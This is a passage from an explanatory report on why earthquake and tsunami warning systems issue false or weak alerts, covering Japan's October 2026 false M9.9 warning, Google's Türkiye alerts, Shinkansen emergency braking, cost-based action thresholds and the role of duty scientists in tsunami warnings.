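The other defect allowed the distant earthquake into the calculation. The software applied a magnitude formula meant for earthquakes in and around Japan, which is unreliable at such distances. JMA had the same problem in July 2020, when it estimated a magnitude 5.8 earthquake near the island of Torishima at 7.3 because the calculation included a station more than 800 km from the source. It then restricted the calculation to stations within 700 km. *緊急地震速報の過大予測、2020年の再発防止機能が働かず 気象庁が謝罪* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that this safeguard was not working in October 2026. The agency made an emergency fix the same evening.

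On 17 November JMA announced that it had repaired both defects. News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* describes the first as a programming defect that allowed two epicentres, and the second as a human error that reintroduced the distant sources during a system update.

The false warning stood for eight minutes. The technology blogger 秋山 (2026) watched it on a public map of live seismometer readings and described it in *【速報】マグニチュード9.9（M9.9）緊急地震速報 千島列島 気象庁から取消通知（筆者は初めて見た）誤報か*. At 12:41:51, the circle marking the predicted arrival of the shaking had reached northern Honshu, Japan's main island, but the stations inside it were quiet. At 12:46:29, the software's 36th update still gave magnitude 9.9. JMA, which had never cancelled a public warning before, withdrew this one at 12:48, after staff saw that waves had arrived without the predicted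 shaking.

The correction spread less well than the warning. Some phones announced the cancellation with the same alarm they had used for the warning. That alarm follows a specification more than 20 years old. By 1:25 p.m., a post about the warning from the prime minister's office had about 4.7 million views, and 秋山 could find no cancellation on the same account. Metropolis' *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026) reported that a railway protection system cut power to part of the bullet train line west of Tokyo, and that trains did not run there again until 12:55.

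The mobile operator Docomo did not deliver the false warning to phones on its network because its system misread data that differed from the usual kind, according to headlines in ケータイ Watch's *16日の緊急地震速報「M9.9」誤報の原因が明らかに、気象庁は緊急修正* (2026). In a real earthquake with similarly unusual data, Docomo's customers would have received no warning on their phones.

### What would have stopped these alerts

The answer differs for each alert. The judgements in this table follow from the causes above, and the time costs are rough.

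| Remedy | Nevada | Sichuan | Japan | Cost in warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject magnitudes above the largest on record | No | No | Yes | None |
| Require one more station | No | Unclear | No | About 3 seconds if it is 20 km farther away, 10 seconds if 60 km |
| Wait two seconds | Probably not | Yes | No | 2 seconds |
| Compare the alert with quiet stations nearby | Probably | Unclear | Yes | None if the waves should already have arrived |
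| Ask a person | Perhaps | Yes, but more slowly than the software | Probably | 10 seconds or more |

A **plausibility limit** is the easiest of these to add. The largest earthquake recorded by instruments, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5, so software could safely refuse to act on a 9.9. It would have to reject the whole estimate, because reducing it to 9.5 would still have set off a huge warning. The limit also catches only absurd errors. With the same defects and a slightly smaller earthquake, the estimate might have been 8.9, which is possible in the Kurils. Nevada had a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake a year before its false 5.9, and Sichuan had a 7.9 in 2008.

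A limit on estimated magnitude that rises as the rupture continues would be more discriminating. It would have capped the first Sichuan estimate at about magnitude 7. The alert would still have been false, but it would have covered a smaller area.

Waiting two seconds before sending the alert would have worked well in Sichuan, where the estimate fell from 7.7 to 3.7 in that time. But S waves travel about 7 km in two seconds, so the wait adds a ring 7 km wide to the area that gets no warning. In a damaging earthquake, that ring contains some of the people in most danger. Waiting would not have corrected the magnitude in the other two cases, because the Nevada estimate stayed at 5.9 and the Japanese one was still 9.9 more than six minutes after the warning. ShakeAlert's Alert Pause delays only the alerts to distant places, which gets some of the benefit without enlarging the area that gets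 no warning.

**Requiring more stations** helps against isolated faults. JMA requires at least two for a public warning, partly because lightning can disturb a single seismometer. In August 2016, noise at one seismometer in Chiba produced a forecast of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake in Tokyo Bay. The forecast was meant only for specialist users but also reached people with smartphone apps, and JMA cancelled it after 15 seconds. Requiring two stations would not be enough against a fault they share. In August 2013, a relay station on land put wrong times on data from seabed seismometers, and JMA's software processed the resulting noise as shaking. Nevada's communications fault was similar. Raising the minimum there from four stations to five would not have stopped the alert, because five had reported. It therefore makes sense to count separate communications paths as well as stations. This would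 delay alerts for real earthquakes wherever most stations share one path.

Other checks make better use of existing data. In June 2024, JMA's software briefly estimated the magnitude of a 6.0 earthquake on the Noto Peninsula as 7.4 and warned much of Honshu. 野口 explains in *2024年の緊急地震速報の発表状況および6月3日の石川県能登地方の地震による過大予測への対応* that the software had wrongly placed the source under Toyama Bay and too deep. It therefore expected the S waves later than they came and fed them into a formula meant for the weaker P waves. To avoid this, JMA has considered comparing horizontal with vertical motion at each station. S waves mostly shake the ground horizontally, so the ratio shows which kind of wave has arrived. This check needs no extra station and hardly any time.

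An earlier change addressed cases where the software treated separate earthquakes as one. This happened in January 2018, when earthquakes in Toyama and off Ibaraki, on opposite sides of Honshu, struck at about the same time. In September 2023, JMA replaced several methods of locating earthquakes with a single one that uses all the data together, as described in 気象庁's *緊急地震速報の技術的改善(令和５年)* (2023).

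The quiet stations in Hokkaido were probably the best evidence against the October warning. On the live map, the supposed earthquake began at 12:36:27, more than three minutes before the warning. By the time the warning was issued, a magnitude 9.9 earthquake in the Kurils should have been shaking much of Hokkaido violently. Software that compared its forecast with those stations could have held the warning back without adding any delay. At the least, it could have withdrawn the warning at about 12:42, six minutes before the staff did.

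The same test is harder to apply in the first seconds of a nearby earthquake, because the waves have not yet reached most stations. P waves travel only 12 km in two seconds, which in Nevada might not be far enough to reach another station.

Human review is least practical where the earthquake is close. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報の提供状況* lists two public warnings in November 2025. The warning for an earthquake in Kumamoto went out 6.1 seconds after detection, and the one for an earthquake off the northeast coast went out after 16.0 seconds. A ten-second review would have more than doubled the first delay. In Nevada, it would have used up all 7 seconds of warning in Carson City and left Reno with 2 seconds, not counting the time needed to deliver the alert.

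October's warning was different because it covered such a large area. When phones sounded in Tokyo, the predicted shaking was still roughly four minutes away, judging by the circle on the map. A duty seismologist could have spent 30 seconds checking the Tokyo part of the warning and left most of that time for people to act. The Hokkaido part would have had to go out at once or, better, be blocked by an automatic test. A system could therefore alert nearby places automatically and have a person check the warnings for distant ones, at least for very large earthquakes, which can do damage hundreds of kilometres away.

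Human error in the update also contributed to the October failure. Replaying the 2020 Torishima earthquake after every update would probably have shown that the 700 km limit no longer worked. Such tests are part of advance approval and use none of the warning time. USGS said in January that it was changing how its software recognises false triggers while keeping alerts extremely fast.

### Türkiye: the alert that was too quiet

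Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses phones as seismometers by reading their accelerometers, which measure movement. When a stationary phone picks up a sudden vibration that looks like an earthquake, it sends a signal and its rough location to Google's servers. A slammed door can shake one phone, so the servers check whether many phones shook in the order a spreading wave would reach them. If so, they estimate the earthquake's source and magnitude and send alerts automatically.

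Phones are not fixed to bedrock and make poor seismometers, but there are a great many of them, including in countries without a dense seismic network. Google sends a quiet notice where it expects weak or light shaking, and a loud alert that takes over the screen where it expects moderate or stronger shaking.

A magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye at 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, when most people were asleep. Google's system detected it but estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. The BBC reported in July 2025 that the system sent only 469 loud alerts, while about half a million people got a quieter notice that was unlikely to wake them. Some 10 million people within 98 miles (158 km) of the epicentre could have received the loud alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning. For a second large earthquake later that day, the system sent 8,158 loud alerts and just under 4 million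 quiet ones.

In *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Science, 2025), Allen and colleagues attribute the failure to limits in the detection algorithms. When they changed the algorithms and replayed the first earthquake, the system sent 10 million loud alerts and 67 million quiet ones. The phones had therefore recorded enough data to reveal a major earthquake. The replay does not establish how many people the alerts would have saved, since people would have had at most 35 seconds of warning, and many live on upper floors they could not have left in time.

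The magnitude error in Türkiye was about three units, as in Sichuan and Japan, but it did far more harm. The error in Sichuan badly frightened people, while in Türkiye millions lost the chance to wake up and take cover in an earthquake that killed tens of thousands. When a missed alert can do this much harm, the basic rule favours a low alert threshold, even if it produces many false alerts.

Some remedies for false alerts would worsen warnings of great earthquakes such as this one. A tight limit on early magnitudes keeps the first estimate low, and requiring detections from more sensors delays it. Developers who add a filter after a false alert therefore need to test it on recordings of large earthquakes as well as on the false alert they want to prevent.

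Google's system has sent few false alerts by comparison. It had sent alerts for 1,279 events by March 2024, and only three of those were false. Thunderstorms caused two, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once caused the third. This rate of about one in 400 counts only alerts for earthquakes that did not happen. The first Türkiye earthquake was a success by this measure because it was real and the system sent alerts.

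Based on user feedback, Allen and colleagues report that 85% of people who received an alert felt shaking. The alert came before the shaking for 36%, during it for 28% and after it for 23%.

In February 2025 Google's system alerted people in Brazil to an earthquake off the coast of São Paulo that had not happened. Google apologised and switched the service off across the country while it investigated. Damaging earthquakes are rare in Brazil, so users there lost little protection. Switching the service off after a false alert in Türkiye would have left people without phone alerts in a country where a large earthquake could come at any time.

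## Trains, lifts and valves that respond to earthquake signals

A person who receives an earthquake alert needs 5 to 15 seconds to take cover. A machine can start to respond in about a second, so engineers have connected earthquake signals directly to equipment. Automatic protective actions include cutting power to a railway, sending a lift to the nearest floor, shutting a pipeline valve and raising fire station doors. An error also has physical effects, such as halting a train or a factory.

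### From a signal to a brake

The equipment receives either an estimate of the earthquake's location and magnitude or a reading from a nearby sensor. Software compares the predicted or measured shaking with a threshold the user chose in advance. If the shaking exceeds that threshold, a switch operates the ordinary controls of the door, valve or motor.

USGS's *ShakeAlert®*, a strategy document for the West Coast system, explains several of these actions. Fire-station doors open early because shaking can jam them. Pipeline valves close to prevent surges and spills. Cranes stop or move to a safe position.

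Many lifts in earthquake zones already have a sensor that shuts them down in strong shaking, but this can trap people until a specialist arrives. With a few seconds' warning, a lift can stop at the nearest floor and open its doors before the shaking starts. *Future of Earthquake Early Warning* (Wu, 2014) assumes in one example that this takes two seconds.

On Japan's Shinkansen high-speed lines, the signal goes to the electrical substations, which cut the power. A device on each train detects the loss and applies the emergency brake, so every train in the section brakes without its driver doing anything.

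### Japan's high-speed lines since 1965

The first Shinkansen line opened in 1964 and has had automatic earthquake protection since 1965. *Technical Progress of Earthquake Early Warning Methods for Shinkansen* (Iwata, 2023) describes how this protection developed. The first seismometers stood in substations beside the track and cut the power when shaking passed a set level. By then the strong waves had reached the line. In 1982 the newly opened Tohoku line, in the northeast, added seismometers on the coast, closer to the sources of large offshore earthquakes.

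In 1992 the line between Tokyo and Osaka began using UrEDAS, a system that estimates an earthquake's location and magnitude from its weak P waves. It took three seconds to send a signal and sometimes stopped trains for very small jolts. Nipponia's *Earthquake warning* (2005) reports that a new version in 2004 cut the delay to two seconds and made needless stops rarer. Iwata explains that the railways still put speed first and accept some error in the estimates.

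A train driver would be a poor check on these signals. *UrEDAS, Urgent Earthquake Detection and Alarm System, Now and Future* (Nakamura, 2004) reports that people on trains at full speed did not notice shaking of about 30% of the acceleration of gravity during a 2001 earthquake in western Japan. In May 2003, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake severely cracked 23 viaduct columns on the Tohoku line. An automatic alarm stopped one train 10 km before the damaged section. Another train farther north received its alarm about ten seconds later, and Nakamura thinks that it was still at full speed and that nobody aboard had noticed the earthquake.

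Three later derailments show what early braking can and cannot do.

| | October 2004 | March 2011 | March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 6.8 | 9.0 | 7.4, two minutes after a 6.1 |
| Speed before braking | 204 km/h | 72 km/h | 154 km/h |
| Speed when the train derailed | 200 km/h | 14 km/h | 0 km/h |

The Shinkansen train that derailed in an earthquake in 2004 was only 9.6 km from the epicentre. The alarm came one second after the first P wave, according to *Earthquake Early Warning and Derailment of Shinkansen Train* (2005). At that distance the S waves follow the P waves by only about two seconds, so the train had roughly a second to brake before they arrived. A diagram by JR East (2005), which runs the line, shows that the train stopped almost 1.8 km past where it was when the system detected the earthquake. The derailment caused no disaster, partly through luck.

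JR East then added seismometers, reinforced its viaducts and fitted its trains with a device that detects a power cut about a second sooner. Beside the wheels, it also fitted guides that catch on the rail and keep a derailed train close to the track.

In the 2011 earthquake, P-wave detection, the fastest part of the system, failed to stop the trains. A coastal seismometer detected the waves, but the software underestimated the earthquake's size. The system instead cut the power under an older kind of rule, when shaking at the coast passed 12% of gravity, and trains began braking about a second later. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Train Derailment Accident in the premises of Sendai station* (2013) describes a test train that braked for about 14 seconds before two of its axles left the rails. By the time it derailed, the train had lost about 96% of its kinetic energy, which depends on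 the square of the speed. None of the 13 people aboard was hurt.

Iwata says braking began about 15 seconds before strong shaking reached the railway. Other trains were going at about 270 km/h. At the braking rates recorded in 2011 and 2022, 4 to 5 km/h per second, they would still have been travelling at about 200 km/h after 15 seconds. They stopped without derailing, which braking alone cannot explain. The reinforced viaducts and differences in how each viaduct shook probably also helped. The viaduct under the test train swayed at its natural frequency, which greatly amplified the movement.

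The World's *How Japan keeps its trains safe from earthquakes* (2025) notes that nobody on the bullet trains was reported killed or injured in the 2011 disaster.

In 2022, a first earthquake triggered the alarm, and the train stopped in 32 seconds. The main earthquake began 74 seconds later and derailed 60 of the stationary train's 68 axles. Six of the 75 passengers had minor injuries. In its 2024 summary, the Japan Transport Safety Board credited the early stop and the wheel guides with preventing worse damage. Its simulations suggest that a moving train would have rocked in much the same way, so it might have derailed at speed.

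### Why each user needs its own threshold

A needless lift stop delays passengers by a few seconds, while a needless plant shutdown may halt production for days, so the two need different thresholds.

Buildings also differ in how much they amplify ground shaking. During the 2011 earthquake, the roofs of some tall buildings in Tokyo shook about 3.5 times as hard as the ground. California requires lifts to shut down when their sensor measures acceleration above 50% of gravity, while Japan sets the limit at 8% to 15%, depending on the building and the lift's position. In Wu's example of a building with 20 to 30 floors, a floor typically shakes about 2.3 times as hard as the ground. Such a building would reach California's limit when the ground acceleration is about 22% of gravity, and Japan's lowest limit at less than 4%.

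Wu, Beck and Heaton, then at the California Institute of Technology, developed a general method for setting such thresholds. They call it earthquake probability-based automated decision-making, or ePAD. It works in four steps:

1. The warning system estimates how strongly the site may shake and how likely each level of shaking is.
2. A model of the building converts each level of shaking into a probability of damage.
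3. A loss model puts the benefit and cost of each possible action into the same unit, such as dollars.
4. Software chooses the action with the highest expected value, including the option of doing nothing.

Engineers can do most of the calculations for steps 2 and 3 in advance, which leaves few to do during an earthquake. With only one possible action, the method reduces to the version of the basic threshold rule that counts the cost of acting whether or not the shaking comes. The system acts when the probability of damage exceeds *C*/*B*, where *C* is that cost and *B* is the loss the action would prevent if damage occurred.

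In their 2012 paper, Wu and colleagues applied the method to an evacuation alarm in an imaginary four-storey office building in Los Angeles. They assumed the alarm would save 8 lives in a full collapse and 1.6 in a partial one, and valued the business lost to an alarm at 0.2 of a life. The best rule was to sound the alarm once the probability of full collapse passed 0.6%. The threshold is low partly because a partial collapse is much more likely than a full one. The example only tests the method, since the usual advice is to take cover indoors.

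Under Wu's method, a less certain forecast lowers the predicted shaking at which the system should act if the action's probability threshold is below 50%. Suppose the lift in Wu's tall building should stop when the probability of dangerous shaking passes 30%. If the prediction of ground shaking were exact, Wu's formula would stop the lift at about 20% of gravity. If the prediction could easily be wrong by a factor of two, the lift should stop at a predicted 15%. For an action whose threshold is above 50%, more uncertainty means the system should wait until it predicts stronger shaking.

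The weakest part of the method is the loss model. Wu acknowledges that it is hard to put a value on saved lives and that overestimating the benefit leads to needless actions. Even with a precise formula, people still have to judge that value, but they must do so before the earthquake.

### Acting now or waiting for the next update

An action may be worth little if the shaking arrives before it is complete, so Wu multiplies its benefit by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as time runs out. For the lift, the factor drops straight to 0 when less than two seconds remain, because the doors would not open in time. The system can then use a quicker backup, such as stopping the lift where it is.

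Waiting also has value because the next update may show that the action is unnecessary. Wu estimates this value by assuming that the next update will reveal exactly how strong the shaking will be. The system acts now only if acting is worth more than waiting.

The hypothetical figures below compare stopping a lift with shutting down a plant. In both cases, damaging shaking has a 50% probability, there is enough time to finish the action if it starts now, and an update will settle whether the shaking is coming.

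| | Lift stops at nearest floor | Plant shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting (*C*) | $50 | $400,000 |
| Loss prevented if damaging shaking comes (*B*) | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Threshold without the option to wait (*C*/*B*) | 1% | 40% |
| Value of acting now | $2,450 | $100,000 |
| Value of waiting, if there is still time to act afterwards | $2,475 | $300,000 |
| Chance of still having time that makes waiting worthwhile | above 99% | above 33% |

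The value of acting now is 0.5*B* − *C*. An owner who waits pays *C* only if the shaking is really coming, so the value of waiting is 0.5(*B* − *C*) multiplied by the chance that there is still time to act. Waiting can save the lift's owner only $25 on average, which does not justify even a small risk of being too late. It can save the plant's owner $200,000 on average, so that owner should accept a much larger risk.

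At a 10% probability of damaging shaking, the lift should still usually stop at once, because acting is worth $450. Shutting the plant would lose $300,000 on average, so the owner should wait.

These figures overstate the value of waiting because they assume the next update will remove all uncertainty, while real updates only reduce it. Wu warns that this assumption could cause too many missed actions. One remedy is to lower the estimated value of waiting by calculating as if the next update were three seconds away when it is really one second away.

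### When stopping causes harm

Emergency braking can itself injure people. *Shinkansen (Bullet Train)*, from Japan's fire and disaster agency (FDMA), tells seated passengers to get down between the seats so that the braking does not throw them forward, and standing passengers to hold a handrail.

A train may also stop in a bad place. A power cut brakes every train in the section, including those in tunnels and on bridges. The 2022 train stopped on a viaduct, where the shaking derailed it and made a door relay malfunction, which opened some of the doors. In 2011 the test train's crew could not leave for more than six hours after the earthquake.

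**Slowing before stopping** reduces some of these risks. A slower train hits anything on the track with less force, and it can leave a tunnel or bridge if the next update shows little danger. This suits an urban railway that gets a fairly long warning. It would not have helped in 2004, when the train needed to brake as hard as it could immediately.

**Staged actions** can reduce the cost of starting an expensive response. Suppose that slowing the plant's pumps costs $5,000 and prevents $200,000 of the loss. The threshold for this step is 2.5%, so the plant could slow the pumps at a 10% probability of damage and shut down fully only if the estimate rises. Wu and colleagues designed ePAD to choose among several actions, but the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 1,024 for ten bridges that can each be opened or closed.

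**Automatic resumption** reduces the cost of false alerts. In one of Wu's lift examples, half the cost of a stop is fixed, for items such as a mandatory inspection. If a lift could restart itself after its own sensor measured no strong shaking, much of that cost would disappear and the threshold for stopping it could be lower.

Restarting a train is more dangerous. If the 2022 train had set off again after a minute, it would have been moving when the magnitude 7.4 earthquake began. Damage can also be hard to see from a control room. In 2021, an earthquake in Chiba, near Tokyo, derailed a driverless train. About ten minutes later, a dispatcher restored the power to move it by remote control. There was an electrical fault, and sparks and smoke came from under the train. It therefore makes sense to let a lift or door reset itself, but have people inspect a railway before trains run again.

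### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

On the US West Coast, automatic actions using ShakeAlert began in 2018, a year before public phone alerts. An organisation can buy equipment from a company licensed by USGS or develop its own under a pilot agreement. SDAO's *Access ShakeAlert® Earthquake Early Warning Messages for Automated Action*, written for local public bodies in Oregon, lists the conditions for pilots. The equipment must tolerate false, missed and late alerts, and its actions must not be able to cause injury, damage or loss. These conditions favour actions that do little harm if the alert is false, such as opening a fire-station door. Taken literally, the second condition would rule out most plant shutdowns and any emergency braking that could throw passengers to the floor.

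Japan accepts more disruptive actions because its trains are so fast. The Shinkansen systems now combine the railways' seismometers with seabed sensors and the Japan Meteorological Agency's warnings. JR East also uses its Shinkansen seismometers and the agency's warnings to stop trains on ordinary lines. More sources make a missed alert less likely, but if any one of them can stop the trains, each adds false alerts. The agency's false warning in October 2026 coincided with a power cut on part of the Shinkansen line west of Tokyo.

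Because braking cannot prevent every derailment, the railways are also changing the track and the trains. JR Central's *Implementation of derailment and deviation countermeasures* (2024) reports that the company had protected about 836 km of the Tokyo–Osaka line by March 2024, with measures such as guard rails that help keep wheels on the track. The company expects to finish the whole line by fiscal 2028. According to Railway PRO's *Japan Develops a New Earthquake-Resistant System for Shinkansen Trains*, JR East will fit trains with dampers that limit sideways swaying, from autumn 2027 through fiscal 2032.

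## Tsunami alerts: a few minutes and a scientist on duty

Tsunamis travel far more slowly than earthquake waves, so most coasts have minutes or hours to prepare instead of seconds. Warning centres use some of that time for real-time approval, in which a scientist on duty looks at the earthquake data before the first message goes out. The scientist has only a few minutes to do this, usually before anyone has measured a tsunami wave.

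### How distance sets the time window

A tsunami forms when something displaces a large amount of water, most often an earthquake that lifts or drops the seafloor. Its speed is roughly √(*gd*), where *g* is gravitational acceleration and *d* is the water depth. At a depth of 4,000 m, a tsunami travels at about 710 km/h, close to the speed of an airliner. At 100 m, it travels at about 110 km/h. An earthquake's P waves are some 30 times faster than a tsunami in the deep ocean.

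In July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, sent waves across the Pacific. They took at least six hours to reach Hawaii and longer to reach California. That is enough time for instruments to measure the waves and for scientists to correct a bad first forecast.

Coasts near the source have almost none of this margin. *The earthquake alert and the tsunami warnings of December 5th* (Marcou, 2025) estimates that a large tsunami from the December 2024 earthquake off northern California could have reached the Humboldt County coast within 10 minutes. If the first message takes 5 minutes, people there have at most 5 minutes to receive it, believe it and get to high ground. *Upgrading Tsunami Warning Systems for Faster and More Accurate Alerts* (Owen, 2025) notes that the earthquake itself may be their only warning. But shaking is an unreliable guide. People felt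 only slight shaking from a 2006 earthquake off Java whose tsunami killed hundreds.

### From the first signal to the cancellation

The United States has two tsunami warning centres, one in Alaska and one in Hawaii. According to the National Weather Service's *Tsunami Warning Center Operations* (2022), each always has two duty scientists available. A typical alert goes through these steps:

1. Seismometers detect the earthquake, and software estimates its location and magnitude. For an earthquake in Hawaii, the *PTWC Operations, Systems and Procedures Manual* (Weinstein, 2011) puts this at a few tens of seconds.
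2. If the readings meet set criteria, the software pages the scientists. For large earthquakes worldwide this usually happens one to several minutes after the rupture starts.
3. The scientists refine the location, depth and magnitude. In Hawaii this was the slowest step, because enough data had to arrive first.
4. They send the message that the preset criteria call for. NOAA's *Tsunami Warning Centers* gives five minutes after the earthquake as the typical time for US and Canadian coasts.
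5. Pressure sensors on the deep seabed and gauges in harbours pick up the tsunami, if there is one. This takes from five minutes to two hours, depending on how far away the nearest instrument is.
6. The scientists compare these readings with computer models and raise, lower or cancel the alert. They normally send updates every 30 to 60 minutes.

The message can take one of four forms.

| US message | When the centres use it | Sets off phone alerts and sirens |
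|---|---|---|
| Warning | Waves above 1 m, or impact unknown | Yes |
| Advisory | Forecast waves of 0.3 to 1 m | No |
| Watch | A tsunami may arrive later | No |
| Information statement | No danger, or scientists are still assessing a distant earthquake | No |

The Washington State Tsunami Program's *United States Tsunami Alerting Analysis* (2026) explains that only a warning, not an advisory, activates WEA, the EAS and tsunami sirens, partly through automated systems that recognise the warning's code. Local officials then decide whether to order an evacuation.

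For most first messages, the criteria use only the earthquake's location, depth and magnitude. Under the West Coast/Alaska Tsunami Warning Center's *Operations Manual* (2004), for example, an earthquake above magnitude 7.0 in the centre's own region triggered a warning for every coast within two hours' tsunami travel. Above magnitude 7.5, the limit rose to three hours.

Thresholds also differ between seas. The *Tsunami Watch Operations Global Service Definition Document* (2025) sets the threshold for an international threat message at magnitude 7.1 in the Pacific and 6.0 in the Mediterranean, where every earthquake is fairly close to some coast. The document comes from the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, the UNESCO body that coordinates tsunami warning.

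Cancelling an alert takes longer than issuing one because it depends on sea-level measurements. The US centres cancel an alert when the expected or observed waves are below 0.3 m and shrinking at most of the places they monitor. A broken gauge can therefore prolong a false alert.

### What the duty scientist can change

Dave Snider, who coordinates warnings at the Alaska centre, calls its first messages "largely procedural" in Owen's *Anatomy of a tsunami warning* (2025). The scientists can correct a bad location or magnitude, but once those are settled, the criteria normally determine the message. Later messages involve more judgement, for example when the forecast for one stretch of coast spans two alert levels.

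In February 2025 scientists at the Hawaii centre first estimated the magnitude of an earthquake southwest of the Cayman Islands at 8.0, which under the centre's protocol called for a warning to Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. The NOAA Science Advisory Board's *Post-Tsunami Review Report on the February 8, 2025, Tsunami Advisory* (2026) describes how they used the time before any waves could arrive to examine the earthquake further. Fourteen minutes after the earthquake began, they issued an advisory instead.

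The scientists were right to hold back. The magnitude turned out to be 7.6, and they cancelled the advisory after a gauge reading of under 10 cm. They knew that the fault there moves mainly sideways, which seldom displaces much water, and that a similar earthquake in 2018 had produced no significant tsunami. The board credits them with preventing an unnecessary evacuation.

But one correct call is weak evidence for relying on this kind of judgement. In 2018 a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on another sideways-moving fault, at Palu in Indonesia, set off underwater landslides and a devastating tsunami. A scientist who reasoned the same way there would have withheld a warning that people needed.

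The scientists' restraint did not prevent confusion either. The US Geological Survey briefly published a magnitude of 6.7. The Alaska centre sent a "no threat" message meant for the mainland over a channel that also reached the islands. On Facebook, automatic translation turned *advertencia*, the Caribbean Spanish word for an advisory, into "warning".

Weinstein argues in the Hawaii centre's manual that the system needs trained scientists because assessing a tsunami is too complicated for a rulebook. The manual describes the preset criteria as deliberately cautious because failing to warn of a dangerous tsunami is unacceptable, even though caution may cause some unnecessary evacuations. Under the international procedure, analysts still assess automatically detected earthquakes before the first message goes out. National centres set their own procedures, and it is unclear whether any now sends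 its first warning without a scientist.

When an earthquake is far away, a warning centre can tell the public that it is still assessing the danger. On 9 October 2026 an earthquake struck Panama. Nine minutes later, the National Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Information Statement Number 1* (2026) gave its magnitude as 8.0 and said scientists were still assessing the danger to the US West Coast, Canada and Alaska. Fourteen minutes after that, *Tsunami Information Statement Number 2* (2026) lowered the magnitude to 7.6, about a quarter of the energy, and ruled out any danger to those coasts. Nobody there had to evacuate in the meantime, but people in Panama could not have waited 23 minutes to learn whether they were in danger.

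### Japan, March 2011: a fast warning that was too weak

The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first public warning of a major tsunami about three minutes after the earthquake of 11 March 2011 began. Staff were on duty, and the system worked as fast as its designers intended. But the agency had estimated the magnitude at 7.9, and it was actually about 9.0, so the earthquake released roughly 45 times as much energy as the estimate implied.

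The forecast wave heights were too low as a result.

| Time | Forecast for Miyagi | Forecast for Iwate and Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| 2:50 p.m. | 6 m | 3 m |
| 3:14 p.m. | 10 m or more | 6 m |
| About 3:30 p.m. | 10 m or more | 10 m or more |

The agency raised its forecast at 3:14 after buoys off the coast recorded a much larger tsunami than it had predicted. Four minutes later, the water at Ofunato, in Iwate, had risen at least 8 m, still more than the new forecast. Many people never received the upgrades, because the earthquake had cut power to televisions and other equipment or they had already left home. Some of those who heard "3 m" thought their sea wall would protect them. Early reports of a first wave only 0.2 m high made matters worse. Nearly 20,000 people died or went missing in the disaster, most of them because of the tsunami.

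A second person checking the first forecast would probably not have prevented this. The agency's quick method produces magnitudes that level off near 8, however large the earthquake. A better method needed about 15 minutes, and it failed that day because the shaking drove the seismometers in Japan off their scales. The staff therefore had no reliable measurement to show how far off the first figure was. They could have assumed the worst, but that was not part of their procedure.

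The agency changed that procedure in March 2013. When an earthquake may be larger than magnitude 8 but its size is still uncertain, the first warning now assumes the largest earthquake that scientists expect in that area. It describes the coming waves as "huge" or "high", and the agency gives heights in metres only once it has a reliable magnitude. The agency also stopped publishing the heights of small early waves while it expects much larger ones. People no longer get a precise figure that could falsely reassure them, but more of these warnings will turn out to be exaggerated.

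Faster measurements could reduce the need for such caution. Magnitude estimates from satellite positioning, which ShakeAlert already uses, do not level off in very large earthquakes. Owen also describes work on tiny changes in gravity that travel at the speed of light and reach instruments before the first P wave. In tests on past earthquakes in Alaska, a computer model used these signals to estimate magnitudes of 7.6 or more in under two minutes. The researchers are now working with Peru's geophysical institute on a real-time version, which should give a magnitude within five minutes. But the earthquake that caused the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami took nearly ten minutes to rupture, so a message sent at five minutes would have gone out when the rupture was only about half finished.

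### California, December 2024: five million people and a 9 cm wave

At 10:44 a.m. on 5 December 2024, an earthquake struck off Humboldt County in northern California. The National Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2024) went out at 10:49. It gave the magnitude as 7.3 and announced a tsunami warning for the coast from Davenport, south of San Francisco, to central Oregon. Owen reports that nearly 5 million people received the warning. The alert on their phones warned that they were in danger and should move to high ground or inland.

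The response was uneven. Berkeley ordered an evacuation, but nearby Alameda, a low-lying island, did not. According to NOAA's *Cape Mendocino, California Tsunami, December 5, 2024*, schools in Pacifica and Arcata evacuated and the regional railway stopped trains through its tunnel under San Francisco Bay. The Associated Press's *What to know about Northern California's rare tsunami warning* (2024) reported that some people drove to the beach for a better view.

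At 11:24 the centre's *Public Tsunami Message Number 2* (2024) revised the magnitude but kept the warning in force. The Independent reported that a gauge at Arena Cove, on the Mendocino coast, measured a wave of 9 cm at 11:46. At 11:54 the centre's *Public Tsunami Message Number 3* (2024) cancelled the warning, 34 minutes after the tsunami had been expected in Crescent City. The Associated Press wrote that the cancellation came before the tsunami was due, but that was true only for places as far away as San Francisco.

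The final magnitude was 7.0. Owen gives 7.1 as an example of a threshold for NOAA tsunami alerts near a Pacific subduction zone, where one plate slides beneath another. If that threshold applied here, a more accurate first estimate might have prevented the warning. Lowering the magnitude later did not end the warning, because by then the centre was waiting for readings from the water.

Some experts doubted the danger from the start. When a columnist for the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2025) saw the earthquake's location, they thought a tsunami was unlikely because earthquakes on that fault move the ground sideways. Marcou argues that the centre should have warned the nearest coast at once and waited for more evidence before alerting the San Francisco Bay Area. He thinks scientists can identify the type of earthquake within a few minutes, while Snider says it can take up to 20 minutes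 after the earthquake ends. The table uses the longer figure, so it shows roughly the most warning time that people would have lost by waiting for this information. The arrival times come from the centre, except Humboldt County's, which comes from Marcou.

| Place | Expected arrival | Time left after the 10:49 warning | Time left if the warning had gone out at 11:04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest Humboldt County coast | by about 10:54 | 5 minutes | None |
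| Fort Bragg | 11:10 | 21 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Crescent City | 11:20 | 31 minutes | 16 minutes |
| San Francisco | 12:10 | 81 minutes | 66 minutes |

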